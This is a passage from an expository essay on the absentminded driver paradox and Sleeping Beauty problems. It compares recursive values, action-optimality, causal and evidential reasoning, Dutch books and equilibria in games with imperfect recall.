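The slope in q for a general plan p is p(1 − 3p)/(1 + p). The driver wants to continue more often if he planned on a p between 0 and 1/3, and less often if he planned on a p above 1/3, so p = 1/3 is again a consistent strategy. The other consistent strategy is p = 0, because a driver who always exits values his trip at zero wherever he is and is indifferent between exiting and continuing.

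A driver who merely forecasts his later opinion and responds to it therefore does worse than one who ignores it. The next table shows the strategy that results from each combination of assumptions when p applies to the rest of the trip, with its ex ante value in brackets.

| | Second intersection counted at 4 − 3p | Second intersection counted at V |
|---|---|---|
| Belief held fixed | 4/9 (1.19) | 1/3 (1.00) |
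| Belief fitted to each strategy | 0.53 (1.28) | 2/3 (1.33) |

Replacing the real payoff with V improves the result only if the driver's beliefs also change with his strategy. Raising p slightly from 2/3 has two effects on the right-hand side of the value equation. He drives past more exits, which lowers his expected value at a rate of 2/5. He also becomes more likely to be at the second intersection, where his prospects are better, which raises it at the same rate. Without the second effect, he would exit more often.

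This is evidential reasoning, because the driver treats his choice as a sign of where he is. If, like Aumann and colleagues, he thinks he controls only his present action, he has no reason to revise his belief about where he is each time he considers a different action.

The two assumptions are easier to separate when the driver cannot randomize. If he always continues, a is 1/2 and the equation gives V = ½V + ½, so V = 1. If he always exits, V is 0. He should therefore keep to his plan of continuing, which seems to settle the version of the problem that Piccione and Rubinstein considered the sharpest.

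But the later self plays no part in this solution, because exiting ends the trip and leaves no later value to reassess. Exiting seemed to be worth 2 and is now worth 0 only because the driver infers from his decision to exit that he is at the first intersection. The evidential driver made the same inference without a recursive equation.

### Is V a payoff?

At p = 2/3, a driver at the second intersection has an expected payoff of 2, but he values his trip at 4/3. His figure includes a one-in-three chance of turning off into the disastrous area, even though he has already passed that exit. A passenger who has been counting exits would know that the trip is now worth 2.

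V is a correct expected payoff for the whole trip, which the driver assigns at both intersections because he can't tell how much of the trip is over. So it isn't the continuation payoff in the usual sense at either intersection. At the first, it happens to equal the continuation payoff, but he gets that figure by adding an overestimate of one possibility to an underestimate of the other.

With perfect recall, an agent doesn't need to choose between real payoffs and later opinions, because both give the same expected payoff. Dong derives this by rewriting the expected payoff at an information set as a sum over the information sets that can come next, each valued as the agent will value it on arrival. A patient awaiting a test result may expect to feel much better or much worse about her prospects tomorrow, but averaging those two future opinions gives the same expected payoff as calculating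 it directly from the outcomes. The driver's later opinion doesn't match his real payoffs in this way, because his prospects improve at the second intersection but his opinion stays the same.

The payoffs in the problem are for where the driver spends the night. Segal's phrase about the utility the driver will "actually have" can be taken literally if the driver cares instead about how hopeful he feels on the road. If he cares about both, the tree should include his hopefulness as an extra payoff at each intersection, counted twice on a trip that reaches both.

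V can still be a sensible price. Suppose that at each intersection a buyer appears with probability s and offers to take over the trip, so that the driver gets the buyer's money and the buyer gets whatever the trip turns out to pay. The driver follows p = 2/3 unless he sells, and accepts every offer. He sells at the first intersection with probability s and at the second with probability s·⅔(1 − s). In the first case he gives up a trip worth 4/3, and in the second a trip worth 2. He breaks even at a price of

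[4/3 + (4/3)(1 − s)] / [1 + ⅔(1 − s)].

If the buyer is always there, the price is 4/3, because the driver always sells at the first intersection. If the buyer appears half the time, the price is 3/2. As buyers become very rare, the price approaches 8/5, because an offer is then almost equally likely at each intersection the driver reaches.

The two competing values at an intersection therefore apply to different situations. A driver who is offered 4/3 for his trip at every intersection has no reason to refuse, even though the average arrival is worth 8/5. A driver who gets one unexpected offer should ask for 8/5. Segal and Dimitri's value suits decisions that he would make at every arrival and that can take effect only once. Choosing a strategy for the whole trip is more like such a decision than like a single surprise offer.

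The gap between 4/3 and 8/5 is harmless if, as *Remarks on the absentminded driver* maintains, a driver can judge his strategy differently on the road without having a reason to abandon it. Segal and Dimitri's approach matters more to someone who thinks a driver should act on the value he assigns when he chooses.

### Does the equation explain consistency or assume it?

If the driver uses frequency beliefs, adjusts them to each strategy and expects to hold the same value at every intersection, then V equals U for all payoffs and all p. The same strategy is therefore best both on the road and at the bar. Since this agreement is guaranteed for any payoffs on a road like his, it is not independent evidence that he should reason this way.

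However, none of the three premises mentions the plan or its ex ante value, and it takes some algebra to see that together they restore that value. The Z-consistent case shows that the premises can't be chosen freely. To this extent the equation explains something, because it identifies an error that a driver makes if he averages real payoffs over arrivals and then treats the result as an average over trips.

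The premise that beliefs must fit the strategy under consideration is harder to defend without presupposing the answer. When the driver compares p = 2/3 with p = 0, he compares a world in which he has always followed the first strategy with one in which he has always followed the second. He made the same comparison at the bar. At an intersection, however, he may already have acted, and the original puzzle was whether this should affect his choice. Letting his beliefs about the past adjust to each option assumes away this difference between the bar and the intersection.

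The approach does have one advantage over action-optimality. V has a single peak at 2/3, so a driver who had forgotten his plan could work it out again from the road, whereas an action-optimal driver follows his plan only because he already has one. If a problem with a single information set has several action-optimal strategies, V is highest only at the ones that are also planning-optimal.

Getting that advantage requires somewhat more complicated reasoning. The driver has to solve an equation whose solution is the formula he used at the bar. If he instead repeats the original calculation, as Wei Dai suggests, he gets the same answer without needing a belief about where he is.

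### Problems without chance moves

Dimitri's 2009 paper proves a general theorem that establishes dynamically consistent choices for "a large class" of finite decision problems "without nature", meaning without chance moves. According to Dong, the method uses the common value only when an action returns the agent to the same information set. If an action leads somewhere else, the agent counts the expected payoff of the part of the tree that starts there.

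The walker with two forks and a gate has such a problem. Switching to "right" at both the fork and the gate seemed to him worth 3/2. But the switch's recursive value is 0, because someone who turns right at every fork never follows the route worth 3. So he keeps to his plan, which is worth 1.

Chance moves are probably excluded because they can produce an inconsistency unrelated to returning to an information set. The bettor who forgets how a coin landed never visits any information set twice. After heads, her value is the expected payoff given heads, which is still 2 under her best plan and 3 if she enters and calls heads. Her equation has no V on the right-hand side, so the recursive method doesn't change her temptation to abandon the plan.

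She would do badly if she applied Segal's principle more widely and counted whatever value she expects to hold at the next information set. Under her plan, she will be sure at the call that the coin landed tails and that calling tails will earn her 4. If she has just seen heads and counts that 4 as her payoff from entering, entering looks better than taking the 2 for staying out. She then enters, calls tails and gets −6.

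Fitting her beliefs to each strategy doesn't solve this. Let h be the probability that she enters after heads, while she always enters after tails and calls tails. At the call she gives heads a probability of h/(1 + h), so her value there is 4 − 10h/(1 + h). Counting that value after heads, she expects

2(1 − h) + h[4 − 10h/(1 + h)].

This is highest at about h = 0.12. She would therefore enter after heads about one time in eight, although each such entry gives her 8 points less than staying out. Her later opinion is a reasonable average over heads and tails, but she is using it when she knows the coin landed heads.

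Dong recognises that the simple recursion breaks down here and modifies it. The thesis calls an agent "sophisticated" if it treats an action as leading to an information set, with all the uncertainty it will have there, instead of to one particular point in that set. After heads, this agent multiplies the value at the call by the total probability of reaching the call and divides it by the probability of reaching it by way of heads. With c as the probability of calling heads and t as the probability of entering after tails, the bettor's value after heads becomes

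2(1 − h) + h(9c − 6) + t(4 − 6c).

Her original plan (h = 0, t = 1, c = 0) is now worth 6 and the tempting revision (h = 1, t = 1, c = 1) is worth 1, so she no longer wants to switch. But she has just seen heads, and the most she can receive after heads is 3, so 6 can't be her expected payoff. The term t(4 − 6c) comes from the bets she would have made if the coin had landed tails.

Dividing both figures by 2 gives 3 and ½, the ex ante values of the plan and the revision. For this comparison, the modified formula is the original planning problem with every number doubled, because heads has a probability of ½. The formula keeps her consistent by making her care about payoffs she knows she can't get. Someone might accept this as a way of sticking to a policy, but it goes well beyond Segal's proposal that an agent should anticipate its own future confusion.

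### When chance is harmless, and when dice are not

Excluding every chance move is stricter than necessary. The coin that sends the driver either to the highway or to his friend's house creates no conflict, because nothing he decides on the highway affects what happens at his friend's. Write U as

U = (expected payoff from runs that miss I) + (probability of reaching I)·V(I).

Changing behaviour at I alone cannot alter the first term or the probability of reaching I, so it raises U exactly when it raises V(I). This equivalence can fail when the agent also changes its behaviour at another information set that lies on runs that miss I, such as the bettor's call.

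A revision can also change how often the agent reaches I. The courier's inferior plan of carrying on at both doors passed the usual review only because he kept his old belief about which door he had reached. If he fits his beliefs to each plan, then under the plan of quitting at both doors, he expects to reach door A only if A came first. He then values that plan at 3 and switches to it, which improves on his original plan.

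Suppose instead that quitting at B when B is the first door gives him −10. Carrying on at both doors is still worth 2 and is now his best plan, since quitting at both is worth ½·3 + ½·(−10) = −3.5 ex ante. But at door A he again values quitting at both at 3, because a courier with that plan reaches A only on the good rounds, having already quit at B and lost 10 on the bad ones. With fitted beliefs, he therefore wants to abandon his best plan. With his old belief, he would have valued quitting at both doors at only 3/2 and kept to his plan.

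Dong's main consistency result states that a strategy is optimal exactly when it is consistent under the modified formula, provided that no two information sets can occur in either order. This condition excludes trees like the courier's.

Leaving out chance moves isn't enough by itself either, because an absentminded agent's own randomization can take their place. Suppose that when the driver arrives home he can take his usual 4 or enter a bet, and that at the motel he can take 0 or enter the same bet. If he enters the bet, he has to say the next day where he spent the night, which he will have forgotten. A correct answer pays 5 if he was at home and 1 if he was at the motel, and he loses 10 for a wrong answer.

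His best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, refuse the bet at home, and accept it at the motel, answering "motel". This gives him the familiar payoffs of 4 and 1 and an ex ante value of 4/3. If he planned to answer "home" instead, he would bet only at home, and his ex ante value would be 5p(1 − p), which is at most 5/4. But when he does get home, he would rather accept the bet and answer "home", because that pays 5 instead of 4.

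He is in the same position as the bettor, although all the randomness in the tree comes from his own strategy. He visits the information set "at home" no more than once, so V there is his expected payoff from that point, and he has the same reason to deviate. His best plan is inconsistent by the usual review of whole plans, so no theorem can establish that kind of consistency for every problem without chance moves.

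## When does an optimal plan survive review at each decision point?

The recursive value V keeps the driver's plan optimal on review by changing what he counts as the value of the next intersection. Under action-optimality, he counts the real payoffs but reviews only his present action, taking his behaviour at any other visit as given. The driver's plan of p = 2/3 passed this test. Piccione and Rubinstein prove in their Proposition 3 that the best plan passes it in every finite decision problem, provided the agent can randomise and holds frequency beliefs.

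### Why the best plan passes

Let b be the agent's strategy and I an information set that it reaches. Write N for the expected number of visits to I, and Q(a) for the expected payoff at I of taking action a now and following b at every other visit. Frequency beliefs give each point h in I the probability P(h | b)/N, so

N·Q(a) = Σ P(h | b) · (continuation payoff from h after action a), summed over the points h in I.

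Suppose that b fails the test. It sometimes takes action a at I, although another action a′ has a higher Q. Now go back to the planning stage and move a small probability ε from a to a′, at every visit to I. On most runs this changes nothing. Runs on which it changes exactly one action produce a gain proportional to ε, and runs on which it changes two or more actions matter only in proportion to ε² or less. Altogether,

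U(changed strategy) − U(b) = ε·N·[Q(a′) − Q(a)] + terms in ε² and higher powers.

If ε is small enough, the first term outweighs the rest, so the changed strategy is better than b. A strategy that fails the test is therefore never planning-optimal.

For the driver, the formula is

U(p + ε) − U(p) = ε(4 − 6p) − 3ε².

The factor 4 − 6p is (1 + p) times the advantage of continuing over exiting at an intersection. The term −3ε² comes from trips on which he departs from his plan at both intersections. At p = 2/3 the factor is zero, so only this loss remains.

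The proof requires frequency beliefs because only they give P(h | b) when multiplied by N. It also requires dice because the agent must be able to change the probability of an action slightly. A driver without dice does best by always continuing, which is worth 1, yet a single exit seems to him to be worth 2. The higher value correctly indicates that he would gain by continuing slightly less often, but he can't do that without dice.

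In a footnote to his 2008 draft, Schwarz objects that the approach works only for special payoffs, and that no choice survives review if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1. But the proposition covers that case too. Exiting is then worth (1 + 4p)/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). These are equal at p = 1/2, which also maximizes the ex ante value, 1 + 3p − 3p².

### A plan that passes without being the best

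The converse of Proposition 3 is false, because the test registers only the term in ε. Aumann and colleagues show this with a road that has three indistinguishable exits. The first pays 7, the second 0 and the third 22, and driving past all of them pays 2. The ex ante value is

U(p) = 7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

Its slope, −7 + 44p − 60p², is zero at p = 7/30 and p = 1/2. At both points exiting and continuing are equally good, so both strategies are action-optimal. The strategy p = 0 is also action-optimal. A driver who always exits knows he is at the first exit, and if he continued once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 7.

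| p | Ex ante value | Expected payoff at an intersection, frequency beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 7.14 |

The best plan is to take the first exit. The strategy p = 7/30 is a local minimum of the ex ante value, so any small change to p would raise that value.

The last column causes more trouble. At p = 1/2, the driver expects to pass 1¾ exits, and his frequency beliefs for the three are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. His continuation payoffs are 6.5, 6 and 12, so at an intersection he expects

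(4/7)·6.5 + (2/7)·6 + (1/7)·12 = 50/7, or about 7.14.

This is more than the 7 he gets by following the best plan. If he knows at an intersection that both strategies pass the test, why shouldn't he adopt the one that seems to give him more?

Here Aumann and colleagues need their claim that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. At an intersection he controls only his action there and cannot choose which stable strategy he follows at every intersection. At the planning stage he compares 7 with 6.5, so he chooses to exit.

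dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a forum post, finds this ad hoc. Even separate people who can't communicate might all settle on the stable strategy with the highest payoff. And if the driver always ends up with the planning-optimal strategy, whatever value he assigns to it on the road, then that value plays no part in his decision. The post concludes that probabilities about one's own location are invalid.

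A less drastic answer is that 50/7 is the wrong quantity to compare with 7. Of eight typical trips at p = 1/2, four end at the first exit, two at the second, one at the third and one beyond it. Their payoffs total 52, or 6.5 per trip. But the driver reaches 14 exits on these trips, and in an average over exits the 22 is counted three times and each 7 only once. JBlack, a reader who replied to dadadarren, describes a different problem in which this average would matter. In that problem, a different person decides at each exit, and everyone who has made a decision receives the trip's full payoff. The strategy p = 1/2 would then pay out 12.5 per trip in total, and always exiting would pay out 7. The single driver collects only once per trip, so the recursive value V, which also counts each trip once, ranks the two strategies correctly, at 6.5 and 7.

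### Two decision theories and two kinds of belief

Aumann and colleagues combine frequency beliefs with a view about what the driver's choice affects. Later work separates the two. Suppose an agent has been following a strategy and considers switching to a different action, or a different lottery over actions, at its current information set. In the definitions that Tewolde and colleagues use, an agent following causal decision theory assumes that only its present action changes, while one following evidential decision theory assumes that it makes the same change at every visit to that information set, including earlier ones. Both assume that their behaviour at other information sets stays the same.

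Combining two decision theories with two belief rules gives four kinds of driver. The table shows the strategy each would have no reason to change, with its ex ante value in brackets.

| | Frequency beliefs | Z-consistent beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2/3 (1.33) | 0.743 (1.32) |
| Evidential | 0.528 (1.28) | 2/3 (1.33) |

The evidential driver with frequency beliefs maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), the expression from Milano and Perea's model. Its slope is zero where 8 − 12p − 6p² = 0, which gives p = 0.528. This driver counts long trips twice, because his beliefs already give extra weight to a trip with two intersections and he then assumes that his choice takes effect at both.

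A causal driver with Z-consistent beliefs has the opposite problem. He gives the first intersection a probability of 1 − p/2, so continuing beats exiting by

(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − 3·(p/2) = 4 − 6.5p + 1.5p².

This is zero at p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. His beliefs give the second intersection, where he should exit, less weight than frequency beliefs would, and his decision theory doesn't compensate, so he drives on too often.

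Even 0.743 is stable only if he values a lottery over the two actions at the average of their values. Schwarz's correction for halfers, which turns a probability q of continuing at the first intersection into q/(2 − q), leaves the two pure actions unchanged but lowers the value of every lottery between them. At p = 0.743, exiting and continuing are then each worth about 1.49, while keeping to the lottery is worth only 1.32. With this correction, the driver has no stable strategy. In his draft, Schwarz tries to avoid this result by arguing that what the driver would do at "any" intersection includes what he does at this one, so he cannot hold the former fixed while he chooses the latter. This restores 2/3 as a stable strategy, but it abandons most of the causal reasoning that defined this driver.

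The two pairings that give 2/3 each count a long trip the right number of times. The causal driver does this through his beliefs, and the evidential driver through the assumed effects of his choice. Schwarz's draft had attributed the paradox to frequency beliefs alone. According to *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015), his later work on the driver supports pairing frequency beliefs with causal decision theory and halfing with evidential decision theory.

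The matched pairings differ in strictness. An evidential agent with Z-consistent beliefs values a strategy at its expected payoff given that the agent reaches the information set. This equals V, although the recursive equation derives V from frequency beliefs. On the road with three exits, such a driver therefore accepts only p = 0, whereas the causal driver accepts three strategies.

Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) with the general result. Every planning-optimal strategy passes the evidential test with Z-consistent beliefs, and every strategy that passes that test also passes the causal test with frequency beliefs. Neither implication holds in reverse. In one of their examples, the agent chooses left, centre or right at an information set it may visit twice, and X or Y at another. The ex ante value is 5lrx + ry, where each letter is the probability of the action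 it stands for. "Always centre, then X" is worth 0 and passes the causal test, since changing one action gains nothing. It fails the evidential test, because choosing left half the time and right half the time would be worth 5/4. But "always right, then Y", which is worth only 1, passes both tests, because improving on it requires changes at both information sets. Evidential reasoning within one information set therefore does not fix the weakness that let "hide left, look left" survive.

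### Bets that catch the mismatched pairings

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed early on that Z-consistent beliefs can cost an agent money. In their Example 5, a fair coin determines whether an agent following a given strategy visits an information set once or twice. Z-consistent beliefs give the single visit a probability of 1/2. At each visit, someone offers the agent a bet that pays $1.10 if this is the single visit and loses $1 otherwise. The agent expects to gain 5 cents, so it accepts. Over the whole problem, it gains $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, an average loss of 45 cents.

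Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of" money pump, rightly, since the agent comes out ahead half the time. A Dutch book is stronger, because the agent accepts, one by one, bets that together guarantee a loss. Hitchcock constructed one in 2004 for Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. As Conitzer describes it, she buys a bet on Sunday that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking she can buy a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads.

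| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
| Bets at wakings | +10 | −10 twice |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer considers each bet exactly fair, and slightly larger prizes would make her want them all. A thirder refuses the bets at wakings.

Draper and Pust replied in 2008, using an earlier observation by Arntzenius, that an evidential halfer also refuses the bets. She assumes that if the coin landed tails, she buys the bet on both days, so she expects ½·10 − ½·20 = −5. Draper and Pust also proposed a different Dutch book, in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering the bet. This book guarantees a loss for some halfers under either decision theory, but not for double halfers, whose confidence in heads stays at 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday.

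Reversing the bets exposes evidential thirders to a sure loss. Suppose Beauty bets 25 on heads at even odds on Sunday, and at each waking is offered a bet that wins 10 if the coin landed tails and loses 30 if it landed heads. An evidential thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts the gain twice, so she expects ⅔·20 − ⅓·30 = 3⅓ and accepts. Across all the bets, she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands. The other three kinds of Beauty refuse the waking bet.

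Milano and Perea wanted frequency beliefs mainly because other beliefs led to a sure loss. But the driver gets from those beliefs to their answer of 0.53 by evidential reasoning, and that combination is open to a sure loss too. Schwarz mentions a simpler way to profit from such a driver by charging him to switch coins. If he left the bar with the best coin, he would pay up to 0.07 on the road for one that makes him continue with probability 0.53, although the switch lowers the value of his trip by 0.06 even before he pays.

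Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books in the original Sleeping Beauty problem and in variants of it. Defending halfing against Dutch books therefore depends on which decision theory Beauty should use. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) accepts that a causal halfer falls for Hitchcock's bets, but argues that causal decision theory does not suit Beauty's problem because she knows that her choice today settles what she does on the other day.

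### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption and constructs a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders.

Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. One fair coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can buy a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she buys every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land. When Tuesday's room is grey, she gains 22 on the first bet and loses 24 on the one she buys on Monday. When it is not grey, she loses 20 on the first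 bet and gains 9 on each of the two she buys after waking.

Suppose she wakes in the white room. Three equally likely cases remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because none of the cases contains more than one white room. The probability that neither room is grey is therefore 2/3. A causal Beauty values the prize at ⅔·33 = 22 and refuses to pay 24. An evidential Beauty reasons that if she accepts in the white room, she would also accept in the black one, since the two situations are perfectly symmetrical. She expects

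⅔·18 − ⅓·24 = 4,

and accepts.

Her mistake comes from a biased sample. She counts what she would do in a black room, but only in cases that also contain a white room. She leaves out the case of black then grey, in which accepting in the black room loses 24, because the white walls she sees rule it out. Judged in advance, always accepting the bet on waking loses 3 on average.

| Agent | Hitchcock's bets at wakings | The reversed bets | White and black rooms |
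|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, frequency beliefs | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Causal, Z-consistent beliefs | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| Evidential, frequency beliefs | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| Evidential, Z-consistent beliefs | refuses | refuses | accepts |

Only the causal agent with frequency beliefs refuses all three. But the last column depends on which decisions an agent's action counts as evidence about. Under the definition that Tewolde and colleagues use, an action is evidence only about visits to the same information set. White and black rooms belong to different sets, and an agent visits each at most once, so their evidential agent behaves like a causal one here and refuses. However, if an action is evidence about a later self because that self reasons in the same way, it is hard to see why the colour of the walls should matter.

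### When the right beliefs earn less

Unlike in the driver's problem, the result of each of these bets does not depend on the others. Conitzer (2015), in the companion paper *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, calls such problems additive. In an additive problem, the agent's actions do not affect how often it wakes or what it then knows, and the total payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each waking.

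Conitzer proves that a causal thirder always maximises her ex ante payoff in additive problems, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. The ex ante payoff is the sum of the payoffs from all possible wakings, each weighted by the probability of its run. Within an information set, frequency beliefs are those same weights, scaled to add up to one, so the best action at a waking is also the one that contributes most to the total. The forgetful passenger's lottery tickets are an example. Aumann and colleagues note that buying a ticket at one intersection is the better choice whatever he does at the other.

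Outside additive problems, an agent can do badly with beliefs that nobody disputes. In Conitzer's example, which involves no coin, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match. Pressing Right now then raises her payoff from $200 to $300 if both are Left, and from nothing to $100 if both are Right. So a causal Beauty presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200.

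Her beliefs can't be at fault, since each day obviously has a probability of 1/3. A variant adds a coin with a 1% chance of tails. If it lands tails, Beauty gets $100 for each press of Left instead of these payoffs. A Beauty who mixes up the odds and is 99% sure of tails will press Left and earn more than one who understands the coin. Conitzer concludes that earnings are an unreliable guide to which beliefs are correct. This is a reply to Shaw (2013), who designed a game in which thirders earn $200 and halfers earn an average of $250, and took this as a point in favour of halfing.

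Proposition 3 still holds in the game with three wakings if Beauty can randomise. Her best strategy, pressing Right with a probability of about 0.15, is worth about $221 and is action-optimal. But always pressing Right is action-optimal too. If the organisers charged her $150 to take part, always pressing Right would lose her $50 for certain, even though always pressing Left would guarantee her a $50 gain. A causal agent with frequency beliefs is therefore safe from sure loss in additive problems, but in others it can follow a strategy that guarantees a loss.

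### A driver who sometimes knows where he is

The proof of Proposition 3 also assumes that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* (Board 2003) gives a counterexample in which this assumption fails.

In their closing comments, Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who knows where he is at the first intersection but at the second thinks he could be at either. His best plan is to continue when he knows he is at the first intersection and exit when he is unsure. This always gets him home, for a payoff of 4. But when he is unsure, he considers the two intersections equally likely, because he reaches both on every trip. Exiting then seems worth ½·0 + ½·4 = 2. Continuing seems worth ½·4 + ½·1 = 2.5, because if this is the first intersection, he can still exit at the next. He therefore wants to continue, even though his best plan is to exit.

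In the proof, each point's weight was the probability of using the instruction there. This driver gives half the weight to the first intersection, even though he never uses the instruction for when he is unsure there. He could correct the mistake by reasoning that if he were at the first intersection, he would know it. But then he would know where he was at both intersections and would no longer be absentminded.

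### When someone else is playing too

In a single-agent problem, a planning-optimal strategy always exists, so Proposition 3 guarantees that an action-optimal strategy exists too. This guarantee matters more when there are opponents, because the usual kind of equilibrium may not exist. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) gives the example of an absent-minded driver fleeing a policeman. The policeman waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second, and a camera ensures that he catches her if she takes the second exit. She gets 1 and he loses 1 if she escapes, and she gets 0 if he catches her.

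Let p be her probability of continuing and w his probability of waiting at the first exit. She escapes with probability

p²w + (1 − p)(1 − w).

This curve is convex in p, so its highest point is at p = 0 or p = 1, and she never gains by randomising at the exits. But if she always exits, he waits at the first exit, and if she always continues, he waits on the highway, so no pair of behavioural strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

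Lambert and colleagues replace the usual equilibrium concepts with four new ones, in which each player reviews only the present action. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of each kind, extending Gilboa's method of dividing a forgetful player into several agents. With perfect recall, the new concepts agree with the usual ones. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also states that every game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium among causal reasoners.

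The driver's chase shows that her strategy in such an equilibrium can be her worst one. In one equilibrium, p = 0.618 and w = 0.447. Exiting and continuing then seem equally good to her at an exit, and both places seem equally good to the policeman. She escapes with probability 0.382. Against this policeman, her chance of escape is lowest where her two actions balance, so no other strategy is worse. Always exiting would raise her chance to 0.553, but she stays at the minimum because she can change only one action at a time.

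Lambert and colleagues accept that their concepts are less relevant when a player has more control over later actions, and mention mixed strategies as an alternative for those cases. For example, before setting out, the driver could toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the first exit or stay on the highway for the whole trip. She would then escape half the time wherever the policeman waits, but only if she remembers at each exit how the coin landed.

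## Does it matter whether the agent remembers its plan?

A decision tree doesn't show whether the fleeing driver remembers her coin toss. Its information sets show what the agent can tell about its position, but not whether it remembers its strategy, may change the strategy along the way, or would remember having changed it. In *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997), Halpern traced much of the apparent inconsistency of forgetful agents to this omission.

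### A remembered switch is a remembered coin

The bettor's best plan is to stay out after heads and, after tails, to enter and call tails. Suppose she sees heads, switches to "enter and call heads", and remembers the switch. Halpern (2003) explains in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that she then knows how the coin landed when she makes her call, because she follows the new plan only after heads and the old one only after tails. She therefore earns 7/2, the same as a bettor with a perfect memory. Yet the tree puts the two points where she calls in one information set, as if she could not tell them apart.

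The difficulty arises even without a switch, because at the call she can already infer from her original plan that the coin landed tails. *From rules to runs* (2015) agrees with Halpern about remembered switches and adds that something similar can happen to players with perfect recall. A player who cannot see her opponent's move may still infer it if she knows his preferences and knows that he is rational.

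Halpern instead models the play and the agent's memory separately. At each moment the environment has a state, such as the list of moves so far, and the agent has a local state, which contains all the information it can use. The agent cannot distinguish two moments if its local state is the same at both. The modeller therefore works out the information sets from the agent's memory instead of drawing them in advance. Changing strategy counts as an action, and the modeller must decide whether the local state includes the current strategy.

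For the bettor, this turns one tree into several problems.

| What she remembers at the call | What she should do | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Her original plan, but no change to it | Keep to the plan | 3 |
| Her current plan, including any change | Switch after heads | 7/2 |
| The rules of the bet, but no plan | Work out the best plan again | 3 |

Once the modeller has settled what she remembers, she has no reason to abandon the plan that is best for that problem.

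The result in the last row holds only because the bet has a single best plan. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs so that a correct call pays 3 and a wrong one loses 6, whichever way the coin lands. Betting only after heads and betting only after tails are now equally good plans, each worth 5/2. A bettor who can't remember which one she chose doesn't know what to call. If she picks one of the two at random every time she has to act, she averages only 1/4, so she would do better to decline the bet and take a certain 2. A fixed rule for breaking ties, such as always preferring heads, would restore the 5/2. The driver doesn't need such a rule, because 2/3 is his only best strategy.

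### Reviewing the plan only on the first visit

Halpern also proposed a version of time consistency in which the agent reviews its strategy only when it first reaches an information set. The driver then assumes that he is at the first intersection, so he keeps his plan of 2/3. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Halpern identified a class of problems, including the driver's, in which the optimal strategies are the same as the time-consistent ones under this assumption.

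One argument for the assumption is that, if the driver's decision to reconsider depends only on what he knows at an intersection, he has the same grounds for it at both. He will therefore reconsider at the first one.

Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to make sense of. They concede that a driver who wants to change his plan might infer that he is at the first intersection, because he would have made the change at the first opportunity. But then he should also draw inferences from not wanting to change it. A driver who is content with 2/3 at the first intersection will often reach the second and be content there too, so being content gives him no reason to rule out the second.

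Halpern and Pass avoid the objection by giving the probabilities a different meaning. They assign each point the probability that the agent reaches it, given that the agent reaches the information set. For the driver, these probabilities are 1 and 2/3. They then evaluate a new strategy from the first point in the set on each path, which in the driver's case gives the ex ante value. The driver no longer has to believe anything strange about where he is, but the calculation doesn't determine what he should believe.

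### Why only 4/9 always passes the program test

Piccione and Rubinstein's program test lets the driver choose at each intersection between his own program (Y) and a lasting replacement (N). Let his program continue with probability p and the replacement with probability s. If he believes that he would have typed Y before, typing N now changes his expected payoff by

(s − p)(4 − 6p − 3s)/(1 + p).

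This is positive whenever s lies between p and (4 − 6p)/3. Some tempting replacement exists unless the two limits coincide, which happens only at p = 4/9. The change in his expected payoff is then −(27/13)(s − 4/9)², which is never positive. (In describing the test, Piccione and Rubinstein print 5/9 as the probability of continuing, but elsewhere in the same paper it is correctly the probability of exiting.)

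The result depends on the new program staying in place, where it does the work of a remembered revision. Suppose instead that typing N overrides the program at the present intersection only. The change in expected payoff becomes

(s − p)(4 − 6p)/(1 + p),

which is zero for every s only if p = 2/3. A driver whose program recommends 4/9 would now override it with s = 1 and expect to gain about 0.51. Each strategy passes the test that matches its own assumption about memory and fails the other.

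Passing the first test doesn't make 4/9 a good program, either. Suppose the driver's program continues with probability 4/9 and the replacement with probability 2/3. At each intersection he assumes that he has turned down the replacement before, so he expects to lose about 0.10 by typing N. He therefore types Y, and his trip has an expected value of 32/27. If he had planned at the bar to type N at the first opportunity, the expected value would have been 4/3.

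### Committed in advance, or free to reconsider

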